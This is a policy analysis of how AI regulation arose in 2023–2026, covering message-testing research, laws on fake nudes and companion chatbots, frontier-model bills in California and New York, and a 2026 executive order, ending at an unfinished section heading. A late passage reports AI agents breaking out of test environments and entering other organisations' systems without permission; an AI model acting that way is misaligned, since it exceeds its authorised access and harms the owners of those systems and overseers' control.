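Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously think that warning about it is a poor way to get AI regulated. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings produced no sustained public mobilisation, while nearer harms do rouse people. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want stricter rules and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

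They rely partly on a survey that Seismic ran in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In various other polls, about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. But concern can differ from salience. When Seismic asked its respondents to rank problems by importance, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey predates the warnings of September 2026 by more than a year, so AI's place in that ranking may have changed.

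Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much further after newspapers reported the deaths of people who had confided in chatbots. The largest rise came in August 2025, after reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. This was the only time that searches for "AI regulation" also rose noticeably. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data illustrative, since people may search as readily out of curiosity as because they want a law.

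Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Mental health and inequality came next, and existential risk came last.

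Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score by three habits of mind: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence of these habits in the case of AI. Their results also fit poorly with the first explanation, since weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but scored better. Perhaps people can picture a bomb more easily than an AI takeover.

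The test also measures only which messages people prefer to others, so a message can come last and still persuade someone who reads it alone. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly affect the theme's average. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the extinction messages might have done better with other wording. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a representative, either. This matters most for jobs, the winning theme, because participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

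If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, campaigns against present harms and campaigns against extinction may help each other. They argue that outrage over a teenager's death could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Such a law would address a present harm but would not help to prevent extinction.

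### A campaign aimed at legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, makes extinction the headline of its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. It has nevertheless won support from politicians in several parties. On 11 September 2026 it published a letter from more than 70 members of the British Parliament (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development and use of superintelligence, and to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

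In Canada, a former safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group did most of the work. Writing as Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, he said he had briefed more than 135 legislators, nearly a third of the country's parliament, for at least half an hour each since July 2025. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. He had a reason to stress his successes, because he was writing to encourage others to do the same work, but anyone can check the public list of supporters.

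These results are compatible with the message test because ControlAI was trying to persuade a few hundred politicians, while Trippenbach and colleagues were studying the general public. A half-hour meeting leaves time to explain an argument that would fail as a slogan. Low salience may even make such meetings easier, since a politician whose voters rarely mention AI has no fixed position to defend. But to the extent that ControlAI succeeds this way, it persuades politicians directly rather than through public alarm. This resembles ordinary lobbying, except that ControlAI represents a cause and not a company.

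The campaign also takes up officials' limited time, as critics worry it will. Ishual's briefings used at least 67 hours of Canadian legislators' time. Some of those hours might have gone to people harmed by biased software, but they might equally have gone to an unrelated issue such as fishing quotas, or to a company's lobbyist. Learning about extinction may also interest a legislator in AI generally and lead them to ask about its other harms, just as the extinction headlines in February 2024 made participants think AI slightly more capable of immediate harm.

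Politicians have since taken the extinction warning further than Trippenbach and colleagues expected. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) describes bills in both Britain and the United States. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Swoboda and colleagues' claim that politicians were not writing laws about future AI was fair in January 2025, but these bills weaken it.

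Sobel's bill is poor evidence that warnings of extinction are crowding out other subjects. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an ordinary member of Parliament a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such a bill would compete seriously with rules on fraud or companion chatbots only if the government adopted it and gave it weeks of parliamentary time.

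## Whether laws follow reported victims or forecasts

Trippenbach and colleagues expected a teenager's death to rouse people who ignore warnings of extinction. Legislators in the United States and Europe have now acted on both kinds of story. Reports of identifiable victims preceded laws on fake nude images and on chatbots that talk to children, while forecasts of catastrophe preceded laws on frontier models in California and New York.

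### Fake nude images

On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned from a friend's texts that someone had used AI to turn ordinary photos of her and two friends into nudes. Within a day, fake nudes of nine girls were circulating at her school (Texas Tribune, 2025). The same month, Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nudes of her. TIME traces the federal Take It Down Act to campaigning by a handful of teenagers, including Berry and Mani.

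The bill's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, gave a similar account to the Associated Press. He said Berry and her mother inspired the bill when they visited his office, after Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to remove one of the fakes. He introduced it in June 2024. It stalled late that year, and the Senate had to pass it again in February 2025, according to FOX 13 News' *Pres. Trump signs 'Take It Down Act' bill*. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May, nineteen and a half months after the images appeared in Aledo. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim notifying them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*.

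Cruz's role is good evidence that the victims' story mattered, because he opposed most AI regulation. But the story was the same in late 2024, when the bill stalled, as in spring 2025, when almost nobody voted against it. By then the people in office had changed, and Melania Trump had lobbied for the bill. President Trump mentioned it in his address to Congress in March 2025, with Berry among the guests. CNN reported that more than 100 organisations supported it, including Meta, TikTok and Google. Many states already had laws against such images, so members of Congress were also extending a familiar rule.

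The European Union acted faster. In early 2026 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, causing what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage. In March members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems to the Digital Omnibus, the bill to delay parts of the AI Act, as the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the law was signed on 8 July, about six months after the outrage began. Companies had until 2 December to comply.

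The EU could move this quickly because a bill amending the relevant law, the omnibus, was already in progress, and most governments wanted it for other reasons. Without it, a ban would have needed its own proposal from the Commission. Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its announcement. Members were voting on the whole package, including the delays, so the result doesn't measure support for the ban.

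The two remedies differ more than the stories behind them. Congress made it a crime to publish the images and required platforms to delete them. The EU banned companies from selling AI systems that can make such images unless the systems have adequate safeguards, and banned anyone from using AI to make them at work or in business. Congress was adding to criminal law, while the EU had a product safety law for AI that it could amend. A victim's story can convince legislators that something must stop, but they still have to decide whether to restrict publishing the images, hosting them, or selling and using the AI systems that make them.

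### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, which made the case widely known. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in California on 30 January 2025. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to Padilla's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. The Assembly passed the bill 59–1 on 10 September, and the Senate approved it 33–3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, just under a year after Garcia sued.

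Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, so his death can't have prompted the bill. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, about two weeks before the final votes, and Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. Raine's father and Garcia testified before a United States Senate subcommittee on 16 September, after the legislature had voted but four weeks before Newsom's decision.

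SB 243 requires companies to tell children that a companion chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and maintain a procedure for users who mention suicide. People injured by a violation can sue. The law was weaker than the campaigners wanted. Tech Policy Press reported that legislators weakened the bill during the session and that the governor's office gave input on it. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, two prominent child safety groups, withdrew their support and backed another bill, AB 1064. OpenAI praised the governor for signing SB 243.

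AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Raine's parents were among those urging Newsom to sign it, as Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. Newsom vetoed it hours after signing SB 243. Newsday quotes him as saying that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Common Sense Media blamed lobbying by technology companies, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

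This veto came when the victims' families had close to their best chance of getting the law they wanted. Public interest in chatbot suicides had just peaked, at least by Google searches. The parents had chosen this bill themselves, but they got a different law on the subject.

Newsom had promised to work on another bill, and early in 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after child safety advocates and other groups objected to its content and the process. But the legislators who wrote the next bill intended to build on the measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Padilla introduced that bill, which became known as Adam's Law, on 17 February. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, seventeen months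 after Adam Raine's death.

The new law is much stricter than SB 243. According to Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, companies must assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it, limit how long children can use it unless a parent changes the setting, and notify a parent of a credible and imminent threat of self-harm. They must also undergo independent audits, whose findings go to the state's attorney general. Families can sue over several kinds of violation. Companies must take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, a requirement that replaces AB 1064's outright prohibition. Lecher (2026) notes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless it was amended, while OpenAI supported the law.

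### Forecasts of catastrophe

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, addressed forecast harms rather than harm to a reported victim. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement nine months earlier. The bill's opening findings warned that future AI could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks.

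Forecasts were enough to persuade most legislators. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. That August, partly at Anthropic's request, legislators dropped a proposed new regulator from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that smaller models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Legislators would find it hard to make that objection to a bill responding to a child's death.

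Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models, and they reported in June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The July version included independent audits starting in 2030, but the final law has none. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees protected for reporting dangers, according to Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

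New York's legislators passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governors there commonly ask for changes in return for signing a bill, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that her request for changes followed lobbying by the technology industry. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

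| Duty or penalty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53 (in effect since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Have an independent audit every year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do not punish whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
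| Report serious incidents within | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | A share of the model's training cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, also shows what the sponsors kept or gained. Companies must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and help fund it, and the office can write further rules. California gave its agency no comparable power. The amended law lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

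Hochul's revision also changed which companies the main duties cover. The original applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amended act, like SB 53, covers those with annual revenue above $500 million. Route Fifty points out that some developers spend billions of dollars of investors' money while earning little, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenue. A company could therefore build one of the most powerful models and be exempt from most of the law, which is odd if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

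Both laws had survived to the end of 2026, though the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, which starts in 2027. The practical effect of California's law still depends on how officials carry it out, and Ziosi and colleagues expect those officials' choices to matter well beyond the state (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

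### What state committees worried about

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI before legislating. They compared all 18 reports that these committees had published, dating from 2020 to 2025, with a catalogue of AI risks drawn from 65 research documents. The committees' reports show which risks officials and their advisers were discussing.

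None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research documents. Only about three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation came up in 61% of the reports, and fraud and manipulation in 44%. The catalogue draws on documents written to list risks, so it would cover more of them than a committee report. But that doesn't explain why the committees gave some risks far more space than others.

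The committees also paid more attention to benefits than to risks. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine areas. In government services, benefits scored 30 of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. No report mentioned a risk of AI in agriculture.

Migineishvili and colleagues suggest that the choice of advisers influenced these priorities. New Jersey's committee promised to prioritise underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from government representatives and from Microsoft and Google. The researchers conclude that industry seems to have been more central than labour or community groups in most states. But they give a full count only for New Jersey and didn't interview anyone, so they cannot show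 that a company's presence changed a recommendation.

Their other main finding is that committees framed harms as individual, not systemic. For biased software, a committee would typically recommend a risk assessment of the model without asking whether the bias came from unequal policing or housing, which improving the model could not fix. A story about one victim encourages the same kind of response. After Setzer's death, legislators could require a chatbot to direct suicidal users to a helpline, which is much easier than addressing the loneliness that had made the chatbot attractive.

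However, the reports were a poor guide to later laws on catastrophe. California and Illinois, both in the sample, went on to regulate frontier models, and SB 53 even covers models that evade their developers' control. In California, the forecasts made it into law through one persistent senator, the campaign groups behind his first bill and the governor's experts. There is no sign that state officials in general shared the concern. Laws based on forecasts are therefore possible, but they depend on a few people.

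### Testing the pattern

Laws based on victims' stories mostly did not pass faster than laws based on forecasts, measured from when each proposal was introduced. They should have passed faster if victims' stories were simply more powerful.

| Proposal | Main story | Introduced | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Victims | June 2024 | Signed May 2025 | 11 |
| SB 243 | Victims | January 2025 | Signed October 2025 | 8 |
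| AB 1064 | Victims | February 2025 | Vetoed October 2025 | 8 |
| Adam's Law | Victims | February 2026 | Signed September 2026 | 7 |
| EU nudification ban | Victims | March 2026 | Signed July 2026 | 4 |
| SB 1047 | Forecasts | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | 8 |
| SB 53 | Forecasts | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | 9 |
| RAISE Act | Forecasts | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | 9 |

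The Californian figures are close together because bills follow the legislature's calendar, which a more shocking story can do little to shorten. Members introduce most bills by February and finish voting by September, and the governor then has about a month to decide.

Measuring the time to a law from the first story rather than from the bill's introduction unfairly favors victims over forecasts, because a victim's case has a specific date and a forecast can go back as far as Turing. The date chosen for victims also makes the response look quicker than it was. People had been making sexual deepfakes of actresses since late 2017, more than seven years before the Take It Down Act, but nobody counts those years because the earlier victims did not get a federal law.

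Cost explains some of the differences better. Large platforms such as Meta and Google already had staff and software for removing images, so a 48-hour deadline added only modest costs. A ban on nudification tools costs a general AI company little if it already blocks such requests. The duties that governors rejected would have cost much more. SB 1047, AB 1064 and the original RAISE Act would all have banned releasing a product that posed certain dangers. Newsom vetoed the first two, and New York removed its ban about three months after Hochul signed it. AB 1064 was the only one of the three that responded to reported victims, and it fared no better than the others.

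But Adam's Law doesn't fit the idea that victim-based laws pass only because they are cheap and narrow. It includes independent audits, which the companies' opponents had failed to keep in either SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it lets families sue, which neither of those laws allows. The parents' story may have made these provisions harder to oppose. They may also have been easier to pass because OpenAI had already endorsed a similar framework and was facing the Raines' lawsuit. An audit of a chatbot's protections for children also threatens less of the company's business than an audit that might delay its next model.

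Party politics also mattered. Jacobson and colleagues found that American legislators divided over AI when a bill raised racial bias, and hardly any of them want to vote against protecting children from sexual images or suicide. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a mistaken facial recognition match. His case became public in June 2020, and that week Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to stop federal use of the technology. Williams testified before a House subcommittee in July 2021. The bill never passed, even after its sponsors reintroduced it. Williams was as identifiable as Berry, and the harm to him was as well documented, but his story involved race and the police, and the bill would have taken a tool away from government agencies.

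Children's deaths do not guarantee a law. Parents whose children had died campaigned for years for a bill that would have given social media companies a general duty to protect minors. The United States Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote. Critics in the House and in civil liberties groups feared that the bill would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, an objection that carried less weight against a law on fake nudes. The 2023 suicide of a Belgian man who had been talking to a chatbot had no comparable effect on the AI Act.

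These failures are easy to overlook because no law carries the victim's name. A fair test would list documented harms and track what followed each one, including those that never led to a bill. The cases here are too few for that, and all the successful American ones involved children. They suggest that a sympathetic victim helps most when the remedy is specific, both parties can support it and at least one large company can accept it. SB 53 met the last two conditions without a victim, after its drafters dropped the audits.

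## Whether alarm or industry prevailed in Washington in 2026

California and New York regulated frontier models only after dropping the provisions that AI companies disliked most. The federal government had no comparable law when two alarms about AI reached Washington in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it would not release to the public because the model was so good at breaking into computers, and in June President Trump signed an executive order on such models. In September, people who worked at Anthropic warned of human extinction, and three weeks later six companies signed an accord with Trump.

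### The idea of a licence

Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave access only to selected partners, mostly technology companies and banks, so they could repair their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

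Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, so it had reasons to want attention. But there was also evidence of the danger from other sources. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Officials were therefore reacting to a new capability as well as to a company's account of it.

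In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was discussing a government review of AI models before release. Staff had already briefed leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, though a White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation". On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models should be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, so Hassett was describing something close to the licence that Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

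The licence met opposition inside the White House before any technology leader is known to have phoned the president. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Officials may also have found the idea useful in negotiations with Congress, which had little to do with Mythos. The administration needed votes for its own AI framework, which would override conflicting state laws, and an industry source told The Daily Signal that Democrats had become more willing to negotiate since hearing of possible vetting (*Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026).

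The government was already testing models on a smaller scale. That same week the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had completed 40 evaluations. A think tank allied with Trump called the centre "chronically underfunded", with about 30 staff and $30 million received since 2024.

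### The cancelled signing

By the week of 18 May, officials from several agencies had spent weeks negotiating the text. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. In an open letter, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives asked the president to go further and to test and approve powerful models before release. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI chief in March but still advised Trump, attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan.

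On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an AI executive order the next afternoon. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) described the draft that day as a plan for voluntary vetting. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

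Musk denies the account of his role. There is more evidence about Sacks. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly argued that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China, and that a voluntary system could later become compulsory. Trump gave the first reason publicly within hours. But he had been using the race with China as an argument since January 2025, so he did not need Sacks to supply it.

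Other explanations circulated. An Axios source said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Politico reported that the best-known chief executives could not attend and would have sent subordinates. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were still competing to run the tests, and people in the industry wondered why the Treasury had such a large role.

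Most of this account comes from anonymous sources who had taken a side. Still, Trump's staff had scheduled the ceremony, so a general dislike of regulation cannot fully explain why he changed course on the day of the ceremony. A late intervention by Sacks explains the timing better, but it doesn't explain why Trump signed nearly the same text twelve days later.

### What the draft required

Reporters disagreed about whether the cancelled order was voluntary. After the June signing, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said the earlier version had "stricter requirements" and, citing an anonymous source, credited Sacks with securing a voluntary framework. The draft, which a source close to the negotiations leaked, settles the question, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The signed text is the White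 House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing or approval | Expressly not authorised | Expressly not authorised, in the same words |
| Government access before other trusted partners receive the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
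| Test for deciding which models are covered | A classified test of cyber capabilities | The same |
| Official who decides | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| Commerce Department official whom the agencies consult | Head of its standards institute | Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |

The cancelled draft was therefore voluntary. Both versions included a statement that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If Sacks obtained that language, as Axios' source said, he did so before the draft leaked, not through his call to Trump on 21 May. Some officials probably wanted compulsory reviews, as Hassett's remarks suggest, but they had lost that argument by the time of the leak. They may have tried again after the cancellation, which would also fit the source's account.

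Sacks's worry about compulsion had some basis, even though the draft expressly ruled it out, because a later president could replace the order with a stricter one and would inherit an agency that already knew how to classify models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that the same worry applied equally to the order Trump signed.

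The cut from 90 days to 30 also matters less than it seems to, because both figures are maximums in a voluntary arrangement. A company could have offered the government a week under either version. The period also ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Still, companies can come to be expected to offer the maximum, and three months is a long time in this industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an analyst who counted six model releases within one three-month period. They still favoured the order, and Frazier had earlier helped propose a similar review.

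### Who won in June

Commentators disagreed about the final order partly because they compared it with different things. Those who compared it with the May draft saw a concession to companies. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the shorter review the industry's "latest victory". The retreat would look much larger in comparison with Hassett's licence. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that concern about Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little. By contrast, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) compared the order with Trump's first year back in office, when he revoked Biden's order and resisted new rules, and called it a notable departure.

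The order's opponents did not get what they wanted either. BGR reports that some industry officials had asked for a 14-day limit. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice-President JD Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the industry and thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war".

"Industry" is also too broad a term for the winning side. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft that Trump cancelled, and both companies, along with Google, praised the order he signed. If the reports are right, the objections came from the heads of Meta and xAI and from Sacks, a venture capitalist and presidential adviser. Meta and xAI competed with Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had restricted programmes for their most dangerous models and might have found a government review easier to accommodate.

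The alarm over Mythos influenced the order's subject more than its strength. People had warned for years about extinction and about AI's effects on jobs and children, but the order had agencies measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological virus, but was poor at hacking, would fall outside the review. Most of the order concerned the government's own defences, including a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. This narrow focus is what one would expect if officials were reacting to Mythos rather than to a general fear of AI.

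Public opinion seems to have had little effect on the order's strength. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May. It found that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. Trump's order gave the government no such power. However, the poll did not measure how important the issue was to these voters.

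CSIS doubted that the order would change what companies did, since the leading developers already shared models with CAISI. The government also had informal powers that the order didn't describe. According to Kahn, the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's similar programme. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw this as a reason to want the order, because without written terms a company's treatment depended on private conversations. On the day Trump signed, Anthropic announced that another 150 organisations would get access.

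### The September warnings

The second episode began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that it could happen "in the next few years".

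Members of Congress responded within a day. On Wednesday Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members had asked for urgent action by Friday. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had long opposed most AI regulation, went on a daytime talk show and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg.

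The people who controlled the timetable reacted differently. Trump said on Thursday that he had no such concerns. The House had four working days left before the November elections, all in the following week. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Two days later, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

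Members of Congress had already been working on AI all summer before the September reaction, and one of the bills that cleared committee would have required developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. The warnings brought many more politicians into the discussion, but they didn't put AI on Congress's agenda or get those bills past House leaders.

Members' responses also depended on whether their party held power. Democrats were in the minority in both houses, so they could demand urgent action without having to write legislation, pass it or answer for its effects. Many spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they might be in control. Coxon did not persuade all of them. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made extreme predictions usually lost credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because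 it would save other committees' staff from learning about AI.

### Hacking by AI agents

Reuters noted that the September warnings followed cases of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacking into outside computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. News of Meta's case appeared in early August, and news of another at Anthropic on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post.

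The incidents are a serious confounder, because politicians who heard both pieces of news in the same week might have called for action even without Coxon's post. But three companies had disclosed incidents by early August, while the burst of statements from Congress came in the three days after 8 September. Many of the politicians explicitly responded to the Anthropic warnings. The House was in recess that week, so its timetable does not explain the timing. Coxon's post therefore probably caused much of the sudden attention.

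However, the same post might have had less effect a year earlier, because a prediction that people will lose control of AI is easier to believe after AI systems have broken out of their test environments. Writers on warning shots say people need the explanation before the incident, but here the incidents came before the most widely heard explanation.

Cases from other countries could help distinguish the two causes. The hacks and the warnings reached London, Brussels and Ottawa at about the same time as Washington, but governments there had different elections, companies and laws to consider. Within the United States, a researcher could compare what each member of Congress said about the August incidents with what they said after Coxon's resignation. Members who spoke only in September would be better evidence that the warning influenced them.

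### Whether the warnings were publicity

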